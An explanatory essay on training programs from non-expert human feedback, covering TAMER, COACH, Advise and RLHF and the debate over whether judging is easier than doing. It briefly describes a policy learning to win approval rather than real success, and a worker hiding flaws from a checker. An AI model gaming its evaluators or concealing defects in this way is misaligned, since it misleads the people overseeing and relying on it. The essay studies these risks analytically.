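# Learning from Non-Expert Feedback: Whether Programs Can Improve by Acting First and Being Criticised Afterwards, and Whether This Is Safe

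## Acting first and being criticised afterwards

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, people judge what it did, and the program changes in response. It grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve by trial and error instead of copying correct answers. According to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the person giving feedback only has to watch the program's behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal that a computer can turn into a number, such as a button press or a spoken "good" or "bad".

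Suppose a robot arm has to put clean cups on a kitchen shelf. The householder cannot program it, and she cannot steer it because she never learned to move its seven joints together with a joystick. But she knows that she wants the cups to stand upright and stay in place.

### The loop

The arm lifts a cup, carries it to the shelf and opens its gripper too early, so the cup tips over. The householder presses the button for "bad". The program then adjusts its internal numbers so that opening the gripper at that height becomes less likely, and on the next attempt the arm lowers the cup further before letting go. She then judges that attempt, and the process repeats.

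*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the terms researchers use to describe this cycle. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the angles of the joints, the grip on the cup and the free space on the shelf. An *action* is whatever the program does next, such as lowering the gripper by a centimetre. The *policy* is the rule by which the program chooses its next action from what it observes. It usually gives a probability for each action in each state, so the program may move differently each time it encounters the same cup in the same place. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, state by state and action by action.

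A *reward* is a number that follows an action and marks it as good or bad. Reinforcement learning usually aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The total matters because an action can look fine and spoil a later one. For example, putting the first cup in the middle of the shelf earns the same immediate reward as putting it at the end, but can leave no room for the last cup.

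*Exploration* means trying actions whose results are not yet known, to learn from them. A program that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never find a better one, so programs commonly take a random action a small share of the time. A critic, meaning a person who judges what the program did, can partly replace this randomness. Knox and Stone observed that each "bad" lowers an action's rating until another action is rated higher, and the program then tries that one without choosing at random. They added that this fails when the critic does not know of a good action or cannot tell its value.

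Criticism comes in several forms. The householder's "good" or "bad" is *evaluative feedback*, which rates an action or outcome without specifying what the arm should have done. If she watches two attempts and picks the better, she gives a *comparison*. If she pushes the gripper lower, she gives a *correction*, which supplies the better action. Corrections carry more information, but as Knox and Stone noted of advice in general, a person sometimes knows that the program did badly without knowing why.

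The program can learn from her judgements directly or through an intermediary. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, engineers collect judgements, train a second program (the *reward model*) to predict what critics would say, and then train the policy to score well on those predictions. The householder may judge a few hundred attempts, and the reward model can then score as many more as the training needs. The policy therefore learns to earn predicted *approval* (what the critic would say about an attempt), which can differ from *success* (whether the attempt was in fact good). For example, the householder may approve of where the program put a cup because it looks stable from the kitchen door, but the cup may fall in the night.

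### What other ways of teaching ask of a person

The best-known alternative is *demonstration*: a person does the task, and the program records the action taken in each state and learns to imitate the person. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to follow forest trails from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker walked. The method requires someone who can do the task, usually by controlling the machine itself. Knox and Stone pointed out that this may not be possible, either because the machine has more moving parts than simple controls can handle or because, as with a simulated helicopter, the controls require an expert.

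Another weakness of demonstration is that it covers only the states that the demonstrator reached. A program that drifts slightly off course enters situations that nobody showed it, makes larger mistakes there, and drifts further. Criticism after the act covers the situations that the program itself gets into, including the bad ones.

A *written reward function* replaces the person watching with code, written beforehand, that defines what counts as good. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, uses one for a version of the video game Pac-Man: 500 points for clearing the board, minus 500 if the ghost catches the player, 10 for each pellet eaten and minus 1 for each step of time. Games make this easy because they already keep score. In the kitchen, a rule that gives ten points for every cup on the shelf takes no points off if the arm knocks over a glass on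 the way. The person who writes the rule doesn't need to be able to place a cup, but must be able to program and must foresee what could go wrong.

An *automatic test* checks the finished attempt without a person. A scale under the shelf could register the weight of six cups, much as software engineers run new code against questions with known answers. Somebody has to find a measurable sign of success and build the instrument that measures it. After that, the test can be run repeatedly by the same standard, and its result can serve as the reward. But it misses whatever its builder left out, so the scale gives the same reading if a cup is on its side. When a really good test exists, there is little reason to ask the householder anything. Her criticism is useful when people can recognise a good result but cannot write down what makes it good.

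### Three meanings of "non-expert"

The householder is a non-expert, but "non-expert" can mean someone who cannot perform the task, cannot judge the result, or does not know how the program learns. Any of these can be true without the others, and studies of "non-expert" teaching do not always specify which applies.

Learning from criticism is attractive when the trainer cannot perform the task. Zhang and colleagues compare the critic to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but can still give useful comments. An earlier survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), states that evaluative feedback does not require an expert performer, only someone who can judge the program's behaviour accurately. The approach therefore still depends heavily on the trainer's judgement.

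Someone who performs a task perfectly can also judge it poorly. The householder puts cups away by hand every day, yet from across the room she may not see that the gripper has cracked a handle. The Pac-Man experiment is a purer case. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to watch recorded games and mark moves as correct or bad. For comparison, they built a simulated judge from a policy that always won. It approved a move if the policy would have made the same one, and otherwise marked it as bad. Over the course of learning, programs averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards with the volunteers' marks, 444 and 372 with the simulated judge's, and 426 and 354 with no criticism. The policy was only one way to win, so the simulated judge marked down moves that belonged to other winning strategies. The volunteers had practised the game beforehand, so the experiment did not test the judgement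 of people who cannot play.

The remaining gap in non-experts' knowledge, how the program learns, shows most clearly in *Sophie's Kitchen*, a computer game in which players teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people play it, who could only send positive or negative messages with the mouse. Everybody understands that flour and eggs go into the bowl before the tray goes into the oven, and all but one of the players succeeded in teaching the task. But they used the messages in ways the learning rule was not designed to handle. The program treated every message as feedback on what had just happened, while 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, apparently to say "use this next". Nearly 70% of all messages were positive, and positive messages already outnumbered negative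 ones in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was doing much right. Some players explained that they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Not all the players were new to machine learning, as they rated their own experience of it at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread.

Critics' beliefs about the learner affect the value of their marks even when the task stays the same. In the Pac-Man study, half of the volunteers judged the games again after hearing that the program would take silence as approval. The averages then fell to 447 and 371, hardly better than the simulated judge on one board and no better on the other.

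The reverse is common in software companies. An engineer who doesn't speak Finnish may know every line of a translation program's learning rule but be unable to judge its Finnish translations.

In much of the early literature, "non-expert" referred to the third lack. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially guided machine learning*, described "ordinary people" as those who are not experts in robotics or machine learning, and Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, hoped for teaching "without any knowledge of the details of the agent's learning process". A report that non-experts trained a program may therefore concern people who could have done the task well themselves. The term is best kept for the harder case of a person who cannot perform the task well. This definition leaves open whether that person can judge how well it is done.

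### From Turing's child machine to comparisons

The idea dates from the beginnings of artificial intelligence. Turing (1950) proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. Part of the education would use punishment and reward signals. Events shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward signal more likely. Turing had tried this on a simple machine and taught it "a few things", but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also recommended including a random element in the machine, which would now be called exploration, and expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

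Turing also saw the main limitation, which is that if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In modern terms, each verdict carries at most one bit, so ten verdicts can single out at most one possibility in 1,024. Turing gave the example of a child who has to learn a long poem by guessing the words and receiving a blow for each wrong guess. He proposed adding "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. He also described learning as looking for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", a phrase that already distinguishes approval from success, though he did not pursue the difference.

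The phrase "learning with a critic" comes from Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973), in *Punish/Reward*. Their learner was an adaptive threshold element, a simple device that weighs its inputs and gives one of two answers, and they had it play blackjack. After a win, the device adjusted itself as though every decision it had made in the game was right, and after a loss, as though the opposite decisions were right. It came close to the best known strategy without prior knowledge of the game or its object. In their terms, a teacher would have supplied the correct decision each time, while the critic judged only the whole sequence, good and bad decisions together. But this critic was the outcome of a card game, an automatic test that is always right about who won. Blackjack also suits the method because a wrong decision has only one opposite. When the arm drops a cup, criticism rules out one movement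 but leaves many others to choose from.

Researchers began in earnest to train programs on people's feedback around 2000. *Cobot* describes a program of the same name that Isbell, Shelton and colleagues released into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. The program could start word games, propose topics or introduce users to each other, and anyone present could reward or punish it. In five months it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments. One user gave 594, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose their favourite word game 99% of the time. Yet the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed this partly to boredom and changing tastes, and partly to satisfied users no longer giving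 feedback. The average reward was therefore a poor measure of whether the program had learned anything.

Cobot and the robot in *Sophie's Kitchen* both treated human verdicts as ordinary reward. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, instead learned to predict the person's verdict and chose the action with the best prediction. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive critic has already taken an action's later consequences into account. Their approach makes it easier to tell which of many actions deserves the credit or blame for a result, but it depends on the pace of the task. In their experience, a person has time to judge each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

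It is hard to criticise each movement of a fast arm, or of a simulated body with many joints and no human shape. People can instead compare examples of the program's behaviour. Researchers had used such comparisons for some years before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues adapted them to deep neural networks. According to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, and a reward model learned from their choices. People could need to judge as little as 1% of the program's actions. Developers of language models later adopted the same method, which became known as RLHF.

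### Improvement and safety

Whether the method deserves trust depends on two questions, the first of which is whether the program improves. Improvement has to mean more success at the task, not just more approval, because the householder may grow more content while the cups stand no more securely. It could also mean that the arm becomes better at placing the cups than she could ever be by steering it.

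The other question is whether the method is safe, both while the program learns and afterwards. Knox and Stone opened their paper by saying that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. Criticism can reduce the number of bad attempts, but it comes after the act, so the arm will already have dropped the cup unless somebody was ready to stop it in time. Later, the householder no longer watches every cup, and the arm keeps doing whatever her criticism has taught it.

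## Whether people can judge what they cannot do

The householder cannot steer the robot arm, yet she sees at once when a cup tips over. The case for teaching by criticism generalises from moments like that one:

1. Recognising a good result takes less skill than producing one.
2. A program can learn from recognition alone, without anybody showing it what to do.
3. Therefore people who cannot do a task can still teach a program to do it.

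Even if judging takes less skill than doing, it doesn't follow that the critic can judge, because judging may still take more skill than the critic has. If building a violin takes ten years of training and judging one takes five, judging is easier, but someone who has never held a violin can't do either.

### From the dinner guest to the class NP

The oldest version of the argument is in Aristotle's *Politics*, which considers whether ordinary citizens who are not fit to hold high office should elect officials and hold them to account. Aristotle first raised the objection that only a physician can judge whether a physician has healed someone, and only people who know geometry will choose a geometer well. He replied that in some arts the maker is not the only judge, or even the best one. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter,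 and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

Aristotle limited this claim to arts whose products people can recognise without possessing the art, and he did not put healing among his examples. His judges all use the product, and one of them, the pilot, is highly trained, though not in carpentry. Aristotle also thought that people who had studied medicine without practising it were as fit to judge as the practitioners. So a person who cannot perform a task may still have learned a great deal about it.

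Aristotle also replied that citizens who judge badly one at a time may together judge as well as the experts, because each notices a different part of what they are judging. This works only if they do not all overlook the same part, and Aristotle doubted that it held for every group.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the modern version of this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that "evaluation is easier than generation", and used this to support a plan in which AI systems would do research on AI safety and people would check the results. His examples came from many fields: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers spend far less effort assessing work than their employees spend doing it.

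He also appealed to a class of mathematical problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) One example is the problem of whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly 1,000. With 40 numbers there are about a trillion possible selections, but anyone who can add can check a proposed selection in a few minutes. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, no method can always quickly solve certain problems whose solutions are quick to check.

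Leike's most detailed evidence concerns scientific papers. He estimates that writing one for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Even so, separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But two committees can agree and both be wrong, and if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed 62.5% of the time. Above all, the reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves. Leike's numbers support the claim that experts judge faster than they produce, but the argument about non-experts depends on people without that expertise being able to judge at all.

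The sporting example does involve people without the expertise. But as Leike notes, a sport has to be easy to follow and hard to play, or nobody would watch it. People designed football so that a crowd could see who scored. The example may therefore not apply to judging tumours, which nobody designed to be easy to assess.

Leike himself listed exceptions to the rule that judging is easier than doing. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether you wrote a given copy of it. Food supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, and buyers without a laboratory can judge them only by how they feel after taking them.

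### Defects a buyer does not see

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the appeal to NP. NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ implies only that where checking is easy, it is easier than finding a solution. How much real work is easy to check remains an open question. Wentworth also gave an example in which checking is harder than generating. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

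Some commenters answered that whoever does the work should also have to supply the evidence. For a program that stops, the newsletter Computer Things explains that the number of steps it takes is enough, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. This works in principle, though the number may be too large for anyone to wait. For most work, however, nobody knows what the evidence would be. A comment under Wentworth's later essay, *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, gives the example of buying a fridge. Nobody can write a formula that is true exactly when this fridge is the best one for this buyer in the long run. Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge is then not a computational problem at all, hard or easy. That seems right, and it means that complexity theory cannot settle whether people can judge fridges, or cups on a shelf.

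Wentworth's main claim is about ordinary goods. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers who do not know what to look for give companies no reason to fix such faults. His example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* is a portable air conditioner that Amazon buyers had rated 4.7 out of 5. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, so warm outside air seeps into the house to replace it. Only four of the 104 reviews gave it one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the warm air. Buyers felt cool standing in front of the machine and concluded that it worked.

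Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, replied that the loss of efficiency was around 25–30%, and that many people might reasonably accept it for the convenience of a single hose. So Wentworth tested his own machine with a second hose made of cardboard, and reported the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, and Christiano had predicted 33–43%. The increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. Wentworth then noticed that the room stayed 13°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off. With the fan on high, the machine cooled the room by a further 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. This agrees with his original view that a second hose roughly doubles the performance, but it is weaker evidence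 than a successful prediction because he chose the calculation after seeing the data.

The episode supports a modest version of his objection. The buyers were right that the machine cooled them, and one commenter pointed out that it had brought Wentworth's room to a comfortable temperature with a single hose. But they could not see the waste, which two well-informed people with a room full of thermometers had trouble measuring. It is much less certain that most goods are like this. Another commenter, by contrast, reported that research into popular products mostly turned up clever features.

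Christiano answered more generally that people find it easier to review papers than to write them, and can tell that software is useful to them without being able to program it. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if overlooking one carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers by that standard either.

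Both are right, and they disagree because a missed defect does more harm in some cases than in others. If the householder overlooks a cracked handle, she loses a cup, so she benefits as long as judging cups is easier than placing them. Where one missed defect can kill, checking has to be reliable, not just easier than doing the task. Wentworth made the same point about advanced AI, arguing that delegation is dangerous if safety requires even one property that people cannot check, however many others they can.

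Christiano also argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, even if it was hard to find. The crack in the handle is a certificate that the cup is damaged. But as *Computer Things* notes, NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers, and "this cup has no flaw" is the "no" answer to the question of whether it has one. One of the commenters wrote that a critic can confirm one fault after another and still have no grounds for believing that none remain. The problem is worse if whoever did the work wants to hide a flaw. Leike accepted this for software that is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, and thought that rewriting the software from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

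### Whether recognition is enough to learn from

In principle, a program can learn from a person who can only recognise a good result. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), anything that can check solutions can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the two differ in the amount of searching required. That search can be very long. If one random movement in a million puts the cup on the shelf and the householder needs ten seconds to judge each, she can expect to watch continuously for nearly four months before she first presses "good". Criticism therefore works best when the program already succeeds occasionally, or when the critic can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

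The critic also makes mistakes, so selecting the attempts she approves raises the average quality without guaranteeing that any particular one is good. If 10 attempts in 1,000 are good, and she approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, she will approve 9 good attempts and 99 bad ones. About 8% of the approved attempts are then good, compared with 1% of all attempts, but most are still bad. If half of all attempts were good, the same critic's approvals would be 90% good.

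This arithmetic assumes that she can tell good from bad. As the program improves, the differences that matter become finer. Early on, she only has to tell a standing cup from a broken one. Later, she may have to choose between two neat rows, one of which will slide when somebody closes the cupboard door. If she approves both equally often, her verdicts won't show which is better, however many she gives. A critic who can tell terrible work from good may be unable to tell good from excellent, so her feedback can stop being useful as the program improves.

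Learning from approval has the advantage that the critic does not have to give reasons. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes people who recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose although they could neither explain it nor write it. But the same passage notes that artistic quality is hard to measure objectively, which makes it hard to tell whether these people are recognising quality or repeating what their teachers told them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds that creative work has to be new as well as good. A reader who has read few novels can enjoy one without knowing whether it is original.

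### Five cases

A customer who could not make a shoe can still tell within a minute that it pinches, and the shoemaker cannot correct her, because comfort is a matter of what she feels. But trying on a shoe does not show her whether it will harm her later. Wentworth describes working out only after his neck grew sore at his desk that he had been bending it to see a badly placed screen. A shoe can likewise feel soft for months while it injures the foot, so the customer's approval in the shop is no evidence that the shoe is harmless.

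People who walk across a bridge can see that it is standing, but this is weak evidence that it was built well. If a badly built bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 99% chance of still standing after one year, while a sound bridge is certain to be standing. Seeing the bridge standing therefore favours "sound" over "bad" by only 100 to 99, and after ten years by about 100 to 90. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. People who cross bridges usually rely on the process. They trust the engineers' training and the inspections, and know almost nothing about the steel. If they rated a robot's bridge by looking at it, the program would learn nothing from their ratings about whether the process was sound.

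A beginner at chess can judge a whole game better than a single move. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) remarks that you do not need to understand the strategy to see who won. But a beginner who watches a player give up the queen to force checkmate five moves later will probably call the move a blunder, and a program that learned from such verdicts would learn to avoid sacrificing pieces. Beginners should therefore judge whole games, although a computer can do this without them because the rules determine who won. The blackjack experiment of 1973 similarly used the outcome of each hand as feedback.

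Medicine was the hard case in Aristotle's chapter, and it still is. The patient can see whether she recovers, but recovery comes late and has many causes. If 90 in 100 people with a certain cough get better whatever the doctor does, a doctor whose diagnoses are always wrong but harmless will still have 90 satisfied patients in every 100. The patient can report that the pain has gone or that the doctor did not listen, but it may take a laboratory test, and someone trained to read it, to establish whether the diagnosis was correct.

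A non-expert can judge a mathematical proof surprisingly well if it is written in a formal language, because a program called a proof checker can check each step. If the checker accepts the proof, that verdict on whether the steps follow is more reliable than one most mathematicians could give by reading it. But the non-expert cannot tell whether the formal statement is the theorem she wanted. The comment about the fridge included a similar case, in which an AI system gives a buyer a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for the buyer's own values. The buyer would still not know whether the proof started from the right assumptions about those values.

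### When a non-expert's verdict is worth having

Four conditions separate the cases that go well from those that go badly:

- The good or bad of the result is visible to the critic.
- It shows before she has to give her verdict.
- It concerns her own preferences.
- There is a check that she can read, even if she could not have made it.

A verdict can be useful without meeting all four conditions. A critic who cannot judge a proof herself can still rely on the proof checker, because she can read its result. She needs no check to report her own preference, but she does need the experience, such as having worn the shoe she is asked about. If she has no check and the question is not one of taste, her verdict is useful only if a fault would be visible while she is still looking. Her verdict on the bridge is not useful, because she has no check, the question is not one of taste, and the fault does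 not show in time.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by Jason Wei, gives a related list of conditions that make a task easy for AI to learn: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, verdicts closely match true quality, and solutions are easy to rank from worse to better. These conditions apply to any kind of checker, including an automatic test. Lay critics have most trouble with the requirement that verdicts match true quality, and how much trouble they have depends on which property of a product they are judging. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. That is true if "works" means that the photographs load, but a layperson can't see whether the site stores her password safely.

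Some proposals are quick to make but slow for anyone to check. Wei's examples are an essay full of factual claims and a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test on a population. Preparation can help, because an answer key or a good set of test cases makes checking trivial even for someone who could not have done the work.

In other fields, even experts have no answer key. Carlsmith divides research into work that a simple number can score, work that experiments or formal proofs can test, and work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Even specialists in fields of the last kind disagree for generations. Adding more lay people does not solve the problem when the subject is too far beyond them. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string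 theory, even with the job split into small parts.

### Authority on comfort, evidence about safety

It is unclear what kind of statement the householder is making when she presses "good". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who judge a language model's answers during training.

In the role that Coyne calls *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers and try to answer as they would. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way in 2022, saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If an annotator in this role disagrees with the designers, they can overrule her.

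An annotator in the role of *evidence* helps establish something that is true or false whatever the designers think. It may be a plain fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a fact about other people, such as whether a community finds a word offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence. But the annotator has to be in a position to know, so for plain facts Coyne recommends choosing experts in the subject.

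An annotator with *authority* helps to set the standard instead of reporting on it, and her verdict counts because of who she is. Coyne's example is whether a language model should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer. He proposes that a randomly chosen, representative group settle such questions as a kind of small legislature. He thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority simply because she holds the job.

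Designers should treat disagreement differently depending on the annotators' role. If ten annotators are reporting on the same dose of medicine and split five to five, at least five are wrong, and the designers should look for better annotators. If the ten are exercising authority, a split reflects what people want, and filtering out the dissenters would defeat the purpose of asking them.

Coyne writes about language models that serve the public, but the distinction is useful in the kitchen too. The householder has a better claim to authority than a lone annotator does, because the shelf is hers. If she wants the handles to point left, left is correct, even if most other households prefer right. But her opinion that a cup will not fall is only evidence, and rather poor evidence if she is looking from the doorway.

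Safety is partly for non-experts to judge, however. How likely the cup is to fall is a question of fact, but the cup's owner decides how much she would mind losing it. Once she knows how large the risk is, she may reasonably accept it for her own crockery, but she has no right to accept a risk on behalf of the neighbour's child who plays under the shelf.

A single button for "good" and "bad" mixes all of this together. Coyne recommends splitting judgements into separate qualities and choosing the annotators, the instructions and the way of combining answers to suit each one. The householder could say whether she likes where the cup is, and someone or something better equipped could test whether it will stay there. The separation matters most when comfort and safety conflict. A passenger in a self-driving car knows best whether the braking felt harsh, but with only one button she may well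 press "bad" after an emergency stop that avoided hitting a cyclist she never saw.

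## How criticism is turned into changed behaviour

When the passenger presses "bad" after the emergency stop, the car's computer receives only a number and a time. A rule has to link that number to one or more of the car's recent actions and determine how much the policy changes. Researchers have tried several rules, which differ in how they interpret a verdict and how much skill they require from the critic. Almost anyone can press a button or point to the better of two attempts. Saying what went wrong requires some understanding of the movement, and taking over the controls requires much of the skill needed to give a demonstration.

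### Buttons for "good" and "bad"

The most obvious rule treats each press as ordinary reward, as Cobot did, and looks for the policy that collects the most, but this easily goes wrong. Suppose the householder presses "bad" when the arm knocks a cup over, then "good" twice as it picks the cup up and sets it straight. The episode adds up to plus one, so the arm gains reward by knocking cups over. Cederborg and colleagues noted that a critic could prevent this only by making the penalty for an accident larger than all her later praise for repairing it, which means keeping a running total in her head.

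TAMER, a 2008 system, picks the action with the best predicted verdict, without adding up the verdicts expected later. Its prediction is a function H(s,a) of the state s and the action a. The method relies on the critic to consider an action's later consequences and to respond quickly. Knox, Glass and colleagues explain in *How humans teach agents* that a human verdict is delayed only by the time the critic takes to decide and press a button. It therefore concerns something that happened moments ago, whereas the final score of a game may depend on a move made long before.

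Suppose the program predicts 0.5 for opening the gripper ten centimetres above the shelf and 0.3 for lowering it further. It opens the gripper, the cup tips over, and the householder presses "bad", which counts as −1. The program then moves its prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards −1, say one fifth, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2. Lowering the gripper now has the higher prediction, so the arm does that next time.

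No program can store a separate prediction for every possible situation. In the first experiments, on the puzzle game Tetris, the program calculated H, its prediction of the trainer's verdict, from features of the board after each move. A verdict on one move therefore also changed the predictions for similar moves. Knox and Stone reported that their program cleared more than 50 lines per game on average by its third game, and learned about ten times faster than the best programs that had no trainer.

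In a slow game like Tetris, the program can assign each verdict to the latest move, but a robot that acts 30 times a second needs another method. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes how TAMER uses a probability distribution over the delay between action and verdict to estimate how likely it is that the critic meant each recent action. If every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, 18 actions share each verdict, and the program needs further verdicts to separate the harmless ones from the one that caused the problem. The choice of distribution is partly guesswork. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a deep neural network to learn a bowling video game, compared a window from 0.28 to 4 seconds with a curve that favours short delays.

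TAMER also depends on critics judging the same action in the same state the same way, however well the program has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people do not. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was not the shortest. Workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. They tended to praise the first step of that round if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to scold otherwise, with average ratings of +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those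 that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed treating a verdict as an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the program usually does. It is written A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions it would usually take in that state. Suppose a good placement is worth 10, a shaky one 5 and a dropped cup 0. While the arm drops nearly every cup, V is close to 0 and a shaky placement has an advantage of about +5. Once the arm places nearly every cup well, V is close to 10 and the same shaky placement has an advantage of about −5. A good placement then has an advantage near 0, so a critic can reasonably stop praising it.

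Their algorithm, COACH, uses the verdict to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's internal numbers, α is a small step size and f is the critic's signal. The last term, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction to move those numbers to make action a more likely in state s. If f is negative, the numbers move the opposite way, and if the critic stays silent, f is zero and nothing changes. For example, a very simple policy might have one internal number, a step size of 1 and an even chance of lowering the gripper or opening it. One "good" after lowering the gripper would raise the probability of that action from 50% to 62%, and one "bad" would reduce it to 38%.

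MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each piece of feedback to the action from six steps earlier and, more weakly, to those before it. A separate button gave strong praise, which the program applied to actions over a much longer period. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed the strong-praise button. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. With COACH, the robot learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned three of the five.

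They also found a case in which praise made TAMER worse. A robot had learned to stay still near a ball after many rapid presses of "good", which added up to a strong signal. When the trainer later praised it once for staying still, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single press as a much lower estimate of how good it was to stay. If its prediction had been 8 for staying and 3 for driving forward, a new target of 1 could have pulled the prediction for staying below 3. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. But the trainer in these robot tests was one of the authors and used strategies borrowed from animal training, so an untrained person might not have done as well.

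A third algorithm, Advise, treats each press as a vote on whether the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced it to make use of feedback without first converting it into reward. Suppose a critic's vote is correct with probability C, and that before she votes the action is as likely to be right as wrong. If the action is right, the probability of a particular series of r votes for it and w votes against it is Cʳ(1−C)ʷ. If it is wrong, the probability is (1−C)ʳCʷ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right, given the votes, is the first expression divided by the sum of both. After cancelling, this is

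Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1−C)ᵈ), where d = r − w.

If an action has two more votes for it than against it, d is 2. When the critic is right 80% of the time, C is 0.8 and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. When C is 0.6, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and reaching 0.94 takes a margin of seven votes. When C is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many times the critic votes.

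The program multiplies this probability by the preference for the action that it has learned from rewards, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the program prefers opening the gripper to lowering it by 70% to 30%, two votes for lowering from a critic with C at 0.8 raise the probability of lowering from 30% to about 45%. Advise can therefore combine human criticism with an automatic score.

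The formula depends on C, which is unknown, and Cederborg and colleagues set it to 0.7 for all their volunteers. It also assumes that each vote is an independent judgement. They acknowledged that this is only approximately true, since someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If the householder cannot see that a certain grip cracks handles, she will approve it every time. With C at 0.6, seven approvals then lead the program to assign a 94% probability to the grip being right, although the last six added no information.

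### How untrained people use the buttons

These three algorithms treat the same press differently, so how well each works depends on how people give feedback. Zhang and colleagues noted in their 2019 survey that whether such algorithms converged in tests with simulated critics depended critically on the feedback being the kind their designers had assumed. Real critics have several habits the designers did not plan for.

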